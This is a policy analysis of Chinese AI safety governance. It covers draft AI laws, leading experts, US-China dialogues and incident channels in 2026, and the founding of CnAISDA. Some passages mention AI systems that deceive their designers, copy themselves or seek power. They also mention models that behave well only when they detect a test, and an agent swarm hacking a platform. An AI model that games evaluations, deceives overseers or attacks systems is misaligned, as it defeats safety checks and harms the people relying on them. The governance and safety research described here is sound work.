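### Scholars' draft laws

Chinese law professors sometimes write a complete bill before the government has one. These drafts "sometimes feed directly into legislative work", according to *Forum* (2023) from DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy. In 2023 China's cabinet, the State Council, announced that it would prepare an AI law, and scholars started work almost immediately.

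Three groups have published drafts of an AI law for China. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (AI Safety in China, 2026) compares their approaches, and Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026) summarizes the two older drafts. The draft from the China University of Political Science and Law group, Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), sets out who would be liable for misuse and would let developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases.

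| Drafting group | First published | Length | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | August 2023 | About 30 pages | A dedicated AI regulator, licences for high-risk activities and special duties for the developers of foundation models |
| China University of Political Science and Law and others | March 2024 | About 30 pages | Rules that depend on risk, with closer governance of advanced systems |
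| Nanjing University | April 2026 | 13 pages | A short "basic law" that lists prohibited and high-risk uses and leaves the details to later regulations |

These are substantial projects. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, the academy's draft by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, lists 30 authors. The drafters also keep revising their work. In 2025, one group added protection for whistleblowers and widened the scope of ethics reviews.

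The government has been less eager for an AI law. The State Council listed one in its plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025, as Geopolitechs reported. Zhang Linghan, who led the drafting at China University of Political Science and Law, responded in two newspaper essays. She argued that the approach was evolving rather than stalling, and that lawmakers could write AI provisions into other laws, such as the road traffic law, according to *AI Safety in China*. In March 2026 the head of the legislature's standing committee, Zhao Leji, promised more research on AI legislation (MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions for 2026*). The next month state media ran two articles that argued against a single national law, one of which said that conditions were "not ripe". Expert drafts were still circulating that autumn, and Concordia AI covered them again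 in Brief #30 of its newsletter on 15 October 2026.

Even so, a draft is useful if a scandal or a new leadership priority makes a law urgent, because officials can draw on clauses that are already written. A draft is also easier to trace than a conversation. If an unusual provision from the Nanjing text appears in an official bill, researchers can check who wrote it first.

### Four policy entrepreneurs

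The four people whom Singer and colleagues profile as central to the founding of CnAISDA reached the government in different ways.

Andrew Yao has the most scientific prestige. He was born in China and spent thirty years at leading American universities, where he did the work that won him the Turing Award. He returned in 2004 to become a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing. His tie to the government rests mainly on its esteem for him, which Xi expressed in a public letter praising his scientific work. Abroad, he is one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

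Yao gives Chinese audiences the same warnings he gives foreigners. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he said that people now knew how to make a new species "many, many, times more powerful than we are", and that humanity would certainly be eliminated if it did nothing. This might sound alarmist from a former diplomat, but Yao is perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China. His best-documented contribution at home is the Yao Class, a highly selective undergraduate programme whose graduates have founded leading AI companies. Some of his former students therefore work in the industry that any AI rules would cover, though it is unclear how many share his fears.

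Xue Lan has had more direct access to official texts. Besides advising the State Council, he chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. He also leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which studies foreign rules and makes recommendations for China, and he is dean of a master's programme in which about 80 percent of the students come from abroad. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which he and Yao wrote with leading Western researchers in 2023, warned that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction and urged large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

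His clearest domestic contribution is the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which the committee issued in September 2021 and which included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi introduced in October 2023, contains almost the same phrase. Sheehan thinks the wording echoes the committee's text, which is consistent with the dates.

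The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The phrase is short and ordinary, and Xi had called for "controllable" AI three years before the committee wrote its norms, so the committee may have been elaborating on his words. But Sheehan thinks the older slogan was about national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, whereas human control of the system itself is a central concern of AI safety researchers. If he is right, the committee gave a familiar official word an additional meaning, which Acharya calls grafting. The committee's working drafts would show whether Xue proposed the sentence and where he found it.

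Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and one of the few women to rise that high in the ministry, brings knowledge of diplomacy. She now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has held long-running talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. In 2019 she led the development of a set of AI principles, including that AI should be safe and controllable. Xi had used the same terms in 2018, and the science ministry's committee used them in June 2019, so the wording is weak evidence of her own influence.

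Fu tends to discuss AI risk as a problem between states. In February 2025 she published "Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference" in the *South China Morning Post*. She can explain to diplomats why a technical danger affects China's foreign relations, and she knows what the foreign ministry is likely to accept. A computer scientist would have to learn how to do this, and what the ministry might accept, from someone like her. She does not appear on CnAISDA's website, although Singer and colleagues consider her closely connected to it, so a formal membership list can omit an important participant.

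Zeng Yi works on brain-inspired AI at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He sits on the national committee that issued the 2021 norms. Of the four, he has the strongest links to the United Nations. He served on its high-level advisory body on AI and briefed the Security Council in 2023, when he warned that advanced AI might cause human extinction. He also signed a statement that year by scientists and executives comparing that risk to pandemics and nuclear war.

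At home, Zeng directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models. He can promote an idea at the UN and try it out in a city institute, without waiting for the national government to create one. But the city's approval doesn't guarantee the central government's, and several institutions were competing for a national role in 2024.

The four's warnings and many of their posts are public, but it is much harder to find out what they proposed in private and what officials rejected.

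### The laboratory head and the intermediary

Zhou Bowen can act on his own recommendations more than a professor on a committee can, because he can assign researchers to AI safety without a ministry's permission. He is director and chief scientist of Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-affiliated institution and one of China's most prolific producers of technical AI safety research. In his first public appearance in that post, at the 2024 conference in Shanghai, he argued that AI research urgently needed to shift toward safety.

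In 2026, for example, the laboratory released AgentDoG, a set of models that monitor AI agents for unsafe behaviour. They are meant to identify where a risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. The researchers also published a benchmark of 500 human-checked agent interactions. Regulators can more easily require safety tests that already exist, and officials may find a Chinese tool easier to adopt than an American one. But the laboratory cannot make companies use its tools, so Zhou still depends on people with access to the rule-makers.

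He and Xue have worked together across that divide. In July 2024 several Chinese institutions, including the laboratory, published a report on AI safety as a global public good, with Xue as lead drafter. They proposed that governments fund tools for assessing risk and share them internationally.

Concordia AI, led by Brian Tse, is an intermediary that works on AI safety full time. It convenes experts, translates documents, publishes research and evaluates models. Its staff resemble the "translators" in Merry's study of human rights, since they explain Chinese policy to foreigners and foreign concerns to Chinese experts. When the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released its draft law in 2023, Concordia AI organized the English version, DigiChina's *Translation* (2023). Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the editors and later joined the writing team of the *International AI Safety Report*,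 a scientific assessment that the British government commissioned.

Concordia AI also works in the other direction. At its forum in Shanghai in July 2026, Xue and Zhou appeared alongside Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the international report. Concordia AI's staff wrote the section on bioethics and biosecurity for a Chinese-language volume organized by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which independently tests leading models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

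Concordia AI's staff follow new papers and regulations in two languages every week, which professors and laboratory directors rarely have time to do. The staff can also introduce people who would not otherwise meet. They lack the standing to brief the Politburo or issue a ministry's ethical norms, so they need people like Xue to take an idea further. They may now depend on such people slightly less, because in spring 2026 TC260 admitted Concordia AI to its new working group on AI safety, where it can comment on standards directly.

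Concordia AI's role also complicates research on China, because foreign readers learn about Chinese AI safety largely from its newsletter, reports and database of more than 700 technical papers. The organization has good access and often describes disagreement and lack of progress, as it did with the objections to an AI law. But it wants AI safety to get more attention, and it naturally reports on the people and documents that discuss the subject. Readers who rely on Concordia AI alone could easily overestimate how much time Chinese officials spend on catastrophic risk.

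## What do joint statements and unofficial dialogues achieve?

Since 2023, Chinese and Western experts have signed several joint warnings about AI and kept meeting to discuss what should follow. These efforts have produced a public record of agreement, as well as contacts that have lasted through bad periods in US-China relations. There is much less evidence that they brought about the agreements between the two governments. Earlier official policy or the AI incidents of 2026 explain most of those agreements more directly.

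### Warnings and assessments

The shortest joint document is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published in May 2023. Its signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, wanted the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The Chinese signatories included Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu who leads an AI institute at Tsinghua University. The statement was short enough for people who disagreed about much else to sign, but it contained no measure that a ministry could adopt. In China, it was probably most useful as a list of eminent names for anyone who wanted to raise the subject.

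*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* was far more specific. A draft circulated in October 2023, and *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024, the day before the second AI summit opened in Seoul. Four of the 25 authors worked at Chinese universities: Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist in Shanghai. The paper recommended that governments be ready to license the development of some systems, restrict those systems' autonomy, and halt development if a model showed worrying capabilities. The Chinese authors supported a power to stop frontier projects while their government was trying to catch up with the United States.

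The *International AI Safety Report* has a closer tie to governments. Britain commissioned it at the Bletchley summit, and about a hundred experts led by Yoshua Bengio produced an interim version in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. A second edition followed in February 2026. Participating governments nominated members of an advisory panel, and China nominated Zeng for the first edition. Yao and Zhang served as senior advisers. The report assesses evidence and recommends no policies, so a government can take part without committing itself to anything. Even so, a Chinese expert can more easily cite a foreign-led assessment at home if Beijing sent someone to help with it.

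### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The participants in these meetings agree on a text each time, so readers can follow how their demands changed.

| Meeting | Main points of the agreed text |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Governments should register the most capable models, track AI incidents and require independent audits. Leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. |
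| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its designers and regulators about these abilities. |
| Venice, September 2024 | States should treat AI safety as a global public good, prepare together for emergencies and fund research on verification. |
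| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should give evidence of safety before deployment. Countries should agree on red lines that they can verify, and researchers should work on systems that are safe by design. |

A government could have adopted most of the Ditchley measures alone. The Venice and Shanghai proposals require governments to cooperate and check each other's compliance, which is much harder. Deception also became more prominent, as one of five red lines in Beijing and a main subject in Shanghai, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test can make a safety check worthless, even one that two governments have agreed on. Li also lists a fifth meeting, in London.

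The organizers invited people who already worried about advanced AI, so the statements are poor evidence of what Chinese scientists in general believe. The signatories also couldn't enforce them. In July 2026, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The Beijing group had wanted no AI system to have roughly this ability.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

An unofficial dialogue, often called Track II, brings together experts or former officials who do not formally represent their governments. The longest-running one on AI and national security began in October 2019 between the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Tsinghua center that Fu Ying leads. By Li's count, it has held twelve rounds, with delegations of nearly 40 experts. Two private foundations fund it.

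Li argues that the dialogue survived a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of US president because it was privately funded. By contrast, US-Chinese cooperation on climate change depended on support from national leaders and shrank when Trump withdrew his in his first term. Li's explanation is plausible, but both governments can also ignore a dialogue that needs nothing from them.

The dialogue's most tangible product is a glossary of AI terms with parallel American and Chinese definitions, first published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. Its compilers wanted each side to understand what the other means, not to make the two countries' policies agree. Clear definitions matter because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. Li considers the glossary more precise than any US government work on AI terms, but found no mechanism for passing its definitions to the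 American standards agency.

Participants also learn who on the other side is worth talking to. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman draw on seven years of the talks to discuss shared concerns about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks, and the prospects for government talks.

### The official record

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to US restrictions on their technology industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two leaders' first substantive joint commitment on AI, but it was narrow and had no means of verification.

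Official talks then lapsed until 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to a new round, with few details, after Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the May outcome more cautiously, as an idea the leaders discussed but did not formalize.

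The United States wanted its September talks with China on AI safety to cover cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept the proposal.

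It accepted within the week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. The two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Their published versions differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese text uses the term AI. The White House instead used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said that both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

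It is unclear whether the November session took place, and neither government seems to have announced one. The public record for the month is as follows:

- On 11 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported Bessent's expectation that a dialogue in Shenzhen would cover methods for testing AI and a direct alert channel.
- On 17 November the governments had still announced no date. They had also not explained who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).
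- On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks but did not mention a session of the dialogue.
- On 20 November Bessent told an American broadcaster that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. The Chinese account contains no such agreement.
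- On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese-language article on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described the next session as set for November.

Officials may have counted their conversations in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. If Bessent's account of the military agreement is accurate, the agreement goes well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement, but only one side has described it.

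### Did the experts' work feed the official results?

The official results can be compared with the earlier unofficial work by people, wording and dates.

Participants in the unofficial dialogue had closer links to the government talks in 2024 than in 2026. Fu was a former vice foreign minister, and the foreign ministry led China's delegation in Geneva. On the American side, Hass had directed China policy at the White House under Barack Obama. But Bessent and He, who arranged the 2026 dialogue, are economic officials. 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reported in *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* that when a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would meet, the foreign ministry's spokesperson referred the question to the responsible department. So Fu's diplomatic contacts were probably less useful in 2026.

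One article suggests that unofficial participants stayed close to the process. In early October 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, previewed the November agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* after speaking to core participants in US-China Track II talks and to people on the Chinese negotiating side. The author expected three subjects: how to classify risks, including which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control; which incidents each side must report, and how quickly; and how to give China and other countries a fuller part in the discussion. The first two resemble what the experts had worked on for years. But the author does not attribute any item to them, and negotiators setting up an incident channel would have to define an incident anyway.

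The wording suggests that the experts had less influence. Xi's call in Shenzhen to keep AI always under human control echoes the 2021 ethical norms, which predate the joint statements, so the statements may have made the phrase more familiar but cannot be its source. The nuclear statement also had an official precedent, since the United States, Britain and France had publicly committed to human control of nuclear decisions in 2022. The scientists' red lines concerned help with building weapons, a different problem. The Brookings-Tsinghua participants are more plausible contributors because they discussed military AI, but they would have been explaining an existing American position to Chinese colleagues.

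The glossary also seems to have had little effect. Its compilers spent years working to ensure that the two sides could describe the technology without confusion, but in September 2026 the governments published the same agreement under two different names.

The timing is the strongest evidence against a large role for the dialogues. By mid-2026 the Brookings-Tsinghua group had been meeting for almost seven years and the International Dialogues for nearly three, but the governments acted only after a series of alarming events. Chow connects the rise in high-level concern to Anthropic's Mythos model, which showed unprecedented ability in cyberattacks in April. The Hugging Face attack followed in July. Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (German Marshall Fund, 2026) mentions further cases involving models from Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot. ABC News' *China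 and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications in the same week that they agreed on the AI channel. Diplomats would normally propose an alert line after frightening incidents, with or without advice from scientists.

The incidents opened a policy window, as Yuyuan Tantian's author wrote in October, and the experts had definitions, contacts and a list of dangers ready. Their influence is therefore more likely to show in the details of the channel than in its existence. As of late November, the governments had not published those details. If they later adopt thresholds that match an unusual definition from the glossary or a joint statement, that would be much better evidence of the experts' influence than anything available so far.

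Unofficial dialogues cannot replace official talks. One reason, Kyle Chan of Brookings argued at an October 2026 event, is that official talks show a "green light from the top in China", which allows institutions there to engage openly (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). Matt Sheehan suggested using the talks for technical exchanges that require no binding limits, such as how to test for loss of control and how to detect a model that behaves differently under evaluation. The Shanghai meeting had discussed much the same problem fifteen months earlier.

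### Can Chinese participants speak freely, and what might leak?

Sceptics doubt that Chinese participants can depart from their government's position. Li, who is sympathetic to the dialogues, concedes that Chinese institutions in this field work closer to the state than Western ones do. This closeness gives them more influence at home, but it also leaves Western co-authors unsure whether a Chinese colleague is offering independent analysis or a prepared message. That uncertainty limits which joint projects are feasible.

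The joint statements are only partial evidence that Chinese participants speak independently of the state. Yao and Xue endorsed powers to halt AI development, which Chinese industrial policy did not promote. But the statements avoid subjects on which Beijing has a firm position, such as Taiwan or its own military programmes, and speaking freely where the state has no fixed view does not show independence. Better evidence would be a Chinese participant publicly standing by a joint statement after officials had contradicted it.

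A participant who repeats the official line can still be useful, because changes in that line over several years show where policy is moving. The main difficulty is telling the official line from personal opinion. A Western expert who mistakes a personal opinion for a signal from Beijing may report a concession that the government never made.

The other worry is that talks about safety will give away useful technology. This was a current concern in September 2026. Twelve days before the New York meeting, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of malicious campaigns to copy US models by training on their outputs. China called the accusation groundless. Safety work can be sensitive. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen shows which steps are difficult, and a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. But broad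 red lines or an emergency telephone number reveal almost nothing. The risk therefore depends on what the two sides exchange, and Chan's proposal of "selective sharing" starts with limited information about incidents, some of it already public.

Some former officials value the talks for what the United States can learn about China. Jeannette Chu, an export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said at an Asia Society event in July 2026 that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". She argued that refusing to talk would keep Americans from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. Chow reported that Chu regarded dialogue as a matter of national self-preservation.

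Her argument may persuade officials in Washington who distrust cooperation, since it does not require them to trust anyone. But Chinese officials can reason the same way, and a Chinese scientist who reads her remarks has good reason to reveal less. A dialogue yields useful intelligence only if participants are somewhat candid, and they are less likely to be candid if they think the other side came to find weaknesses.

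Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Fu's center, told Lim and Kok that the American proposal for an alert channel requires only that both countries acknowledge shared vulnerabilities, and could help them clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. But in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts on the direct line. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, doubts that arms control is a suitable framework at this stage. At the Brookings event, he cited differing perceptions of risk and a lack of data, and suggested that standards and guidelines were more realistic.

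### Chinese experts in Washington

Influence can also run from China to the United States. In April 2026 Xue and Zeng joined a panel on AI that Senator Bernie Sanders organized. American opponents of slowing AI development often argue that China would race ahead, and Lim and Kok note that even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned about a Chinese lead while calling for a slowdown. Sanders could answer this argument by showing that senior Chinese experts also feared losing control of AI.

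Xue and Zeng gave Sanders evidence for a position he already held, much as foreign scientists' signatures help Chinese advocates at home. He had discussed the dangers of AI publicly with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton in November 2025 and called for a moratorium on new AI data centers that December. In Acharya's terms, Sanders was the insider proponent, and he ran the same risk of looking like a mouthpiece for outsiders. A critic could easily say that two advisers with ties to the Chinese state had come to encourage America to slow down.

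California state senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation with China might be slow, and that California could try things first and build trust. Welch notes, however, that Trump had rejected calls to slow frontier development before the September summit. On the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he opposed regulating AI globally.

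## How did China get its counterpart to the AI safety institutes?

The unofficial dialogues gave Chinese experts foreign colleagues, but China still had no official body for dealing with foreign governments. The British and American AI safety institutes provided a model for such a body in November 2023, and China launched its counterpart, CnAISDA, in February 2025.

### Why the experts wanted an institute

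According to Singer and colleagues, the British and American institutes made a group of well-connected Chinese experts increasingly keen to found a counterpart. Several government-linked bodies in China were already doing similar work, including testing AI models, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, an October 2024 survey by Singer's co-authors Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organization. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, ran an evaluation platform that checked AI outputs for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". One of its benchmarks apparently also tested whether models appealed for rights, which is relevant to fears of AI taking over. Shanghai AI Laboratory had published a benchmark that covered help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

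China lacked a single body that could represent all of these abroad, which began to matter in 2024. At the Seoul summit in May, a group of governments committed to building a network of AI safety institutes. China attended but was not part of that group. In November the network's ten founding members met in San Francisco. Individual Chinese experts joined some sessions, but China was not a formal member.

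DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists three explanations that observers discussed in private for China's absence from the network of AI safety institutes. Chinese ministries may have been slow to agree on an institute, the organizers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared that they would found an institute and still not be invited. A participant in the Paris summit wrote for Geopolitechs that the Chinese delegation saw the network as a Western effort to set the rules for testing AI without China. A Chinese institute would remove one reason for leaving China out.

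### From a conference panel to a party decision

The first public sign of a Chinese institute came in June 2024, at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research institution. During a panel on AI safety, several Chinese panelists responded to comments by Max Tegmark, a US-based AI researcher, with enthusiasm for a Chinese institute. The idea therefore had support among experts before any Chinese leader had publicly endorsed anything like it. But because the panelists were answering a foreign guest, the exchange is poor evidence of how hard they were pressing officials at home.

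A month later, the party's leaders set out economic and social policy for the next five years at a meeting called the Third Plenum. Their decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Singer and colleagues call this the party's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety up to that point.

It is much less clear which risks the leaders had in mind. The goal appeared in a passage on major threats to public safety, such as pandemics and cyberattacks. The official explanation of the decision mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. An official from Jiangsu province went further in the party's main newspaper, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable. But this was a provincial official's interpretation of a central text, and others could interpret it differently.

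The leaders had not promised an institute either. A supervision system would constrain Chinese companies, whereas CnAISDA mostly talks to foreigners. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later article by Singer, Elmgren and Guest in AI Frontiers, describes what emerged as "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". The decision therefore probably helped the experts by making their proposal politically safe, but it is hard to read as an order that they carried out.

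### Rival bids in Beijing and Shanghai

Several groups wanted to become the national institute. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. A group in Shanghai launched in July, and in September Zeng followed with Beijing-AISI, which has a similar name to the Shanghai group and serves the city of Beijing. Websites also appeared that purported to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. Rumours spread about who would lead the real one, and in early November policy experts in Beijing were still saying nobody had announced it.

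Zeng's bid is the best documented. In a speech at the United Nations in September 2024, he showed a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to an AI safety institute. That name is an exact translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. A website with the same Chinese name was online that month, but it listed no people or organizations.

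This is a much closer match than a shared phrase like "controllable AI". Zeng may have supplied the name, or he may have heard of a plan others were already discussing. Either way, somebody had settled on the name at least four months before the launch. France and India also chose coalitions, but they didn't announce theirs until January 2025. If the September name already described the design, China did not copy the idea of a network from them.

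Zeng got only part of what he had sought. CnAISDA's founders left out Beijing-AISI and the Shanghai group, but they included the Institute of Automation, where Zeng is a professor, and listed him as one of the association's ten experts.

### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA's website appeared shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. It was only in English, many of its links did not work, and it named no director. The summit's list of side events described the association as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the launch at one of those events, scheduled for 11 February, where academics and a retired diplomat introduced the association. China's vice-premier Zhang Guoqing was at the summit as Xi Jinping's special envoy, but Geopolitechs describes the government delegation as low-key.

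The retired diplomat was Fu Ying, who told the Paris audience that CnAISDA was equivalent to other countries' institutes. In her newspaper article on the launch, she urged the great AI powers to make room for work on catastrophic risks. She also defended open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, against Yoshua Bengio's warning that releasing ever more powerful ones could lead to catastrophe. Fu conceded that they may be easier to misuse but argued that openness makes problems easier to find. She was therefore endorsing a foreign concern but rejecting a remedy that would have hurt Chinese companies, which include many of the leading open-source developers.

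The founders built CnAISDA to join an international conversation about safety just as several governments were losing interest in it. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and Chinese participants noticed that the mood had shifted toward development and innovation. In March the United States put BAAI, one of CnAISDA's members, on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfer. The listing probably discourages American researchers from technical work with BAAI, though it does not forbid conversation.

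Some accounts give a later founding date. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States, puts it in June 2025. That may be a confusion with the publication date of Singer and colleagues' study of CnAISDA, which came out that month and is cited in the memo. The error could mislead anyone trying to establish cause and effect. For example, it places the founding after the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025, but the association had already existed for two months by then.

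### A network without a winner

CnAISDA has eight member institutions:

- two universities, Tsinghua and Peking;
- four research institutes: BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- two bodies under the industry ministry: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

The association is centered at Tsinghua. Its address and telephone number are there, as are many of the experts who have spoken publicly about catastrophic risks.

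Unlike the other members, CCID had played little part in international discussions of AI. Much of its work is supporting industry bodies, including the national semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been included to provide administrative help, or because someone wanted it to represent industrial development and balance the safety experts. The second explanation would fit the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, but there is no direct evidence for either.

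Singer and colleagues argue that forming a network let the government avoid choosing among institutions with competing claims. Each member keeps its own work and gains some prestige. Geopolitechs is more critical, describing "a loose network without a secretariat or executive body". It suggests that no institution had emerged as a leader on AI safety and that Beijing either had not decided what it wanted or preferred to leave things as they were. These explanations are compatible, because an undecided government has good reason to avoid picking a winner. It can later give one member more authority without closing the network.

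CnAISDA's lack of resources supports the more sceptical view. The British institute started with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research team or budget at CnAISDA in June 2025, and their later article for AI Frontiers reported no change. CnAISDA's members have laboratories and researchers, but any that test models do so under their own names and choose their own methods, and CnAISDA has no evident way to make them work together.

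CnAISDA's link to the government is also unclear. Fu wrote that the founders had government support, without saying whose. Singer and colleagues thought the sponsor might be the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at that commission, told an audience in Shanghai that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, he was the first official to confirm this in public. His job makes the commission a somewhat more likely sponsor, but "support" could mean anything from funding to permission.

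### Two names

CnAISDA's English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name translates as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network. Singer and colleagues suggest that its founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home.

The Chinese name puts development before *anquan*, an order that would be familiar to a Chinese official. Balancing the two is one of Xi's core themes, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI also put development first. The English name breaks with this habit by putting safety first, which brings the association closer to the foreign institutes. Its web address also contains the letters "aisi", the usual abbreviation for an AI safety institute.

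"Association" is a stranger choice, because the Chinese word means "network" and Fu used "Network" in her article. The founders may have wanted to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which China had not joined. "Association" also sounds more like a real organization than "network" does, which would have been useful in Paris.

### The launch document

At the launch, CnAISDA presented six proposals in English and Chinese. The proposals noted that other countries had created institutes to speed up "evaluation, research, and standard setting", wording that closely resembles the British government's description of its own institute's work.

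| Proposal | What the authors ask for | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Global governance of AI safety | The UN as the central forum, with AI safety institutes sharing good practice and states able to curb dangerous models | Both: Chinese diplomacy for the UN's role, foreign practice for the institutes' role |
| Misuse | Joint action against disinformation and against use by terrorists, extremists and organized crime, with respect for local law | Mainly Chinese official concerns, though foreign institutes study misuse too |
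| Severe risks | Scientific agreement on red lines, early warning of catastrophic or existential risks, and more safety research | Foreign institutes and the scientists' joint statements |
| Transparency and accountability | Shared information on standards, regulation and research | Mainly foreign institutes |
| Technical safeguards | International research networks, expert panels on risk, and exchange of tools | Foreign institutes and the *International AI Safety Report* |
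| Capacity-building | Help for developing countries with infrastructure, testing platforms and policy | Mainly Chinese diplomacy |

The proposal on severe risks is the most striking, because a Chinese body with government backing was using the vocabulary of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The English version proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version proposes early warning about such systems without mentioning thresholds. The English proposal is more demanding, because people have to set a threshold in advance, while a warning can be a matter of judgement. Only foreign readers saw this stronger proposal, though the difference may come from a translator.

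The paper's diplomatic language is easier to trace. It asks everyone to uphold "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits", a stock formula of Chinese foreign policy. It also puts the UN at the centre, although the association was a way for China to work with foreign governments outside the UN.

All six proposals concern what countries should do together. None requires CnAISDA's members to test a Chinese model or requires a Chinese company to change one. This made the document easy for officials to accept, but it also makes the document's mention of existential risk limited evidence about policy inside China.

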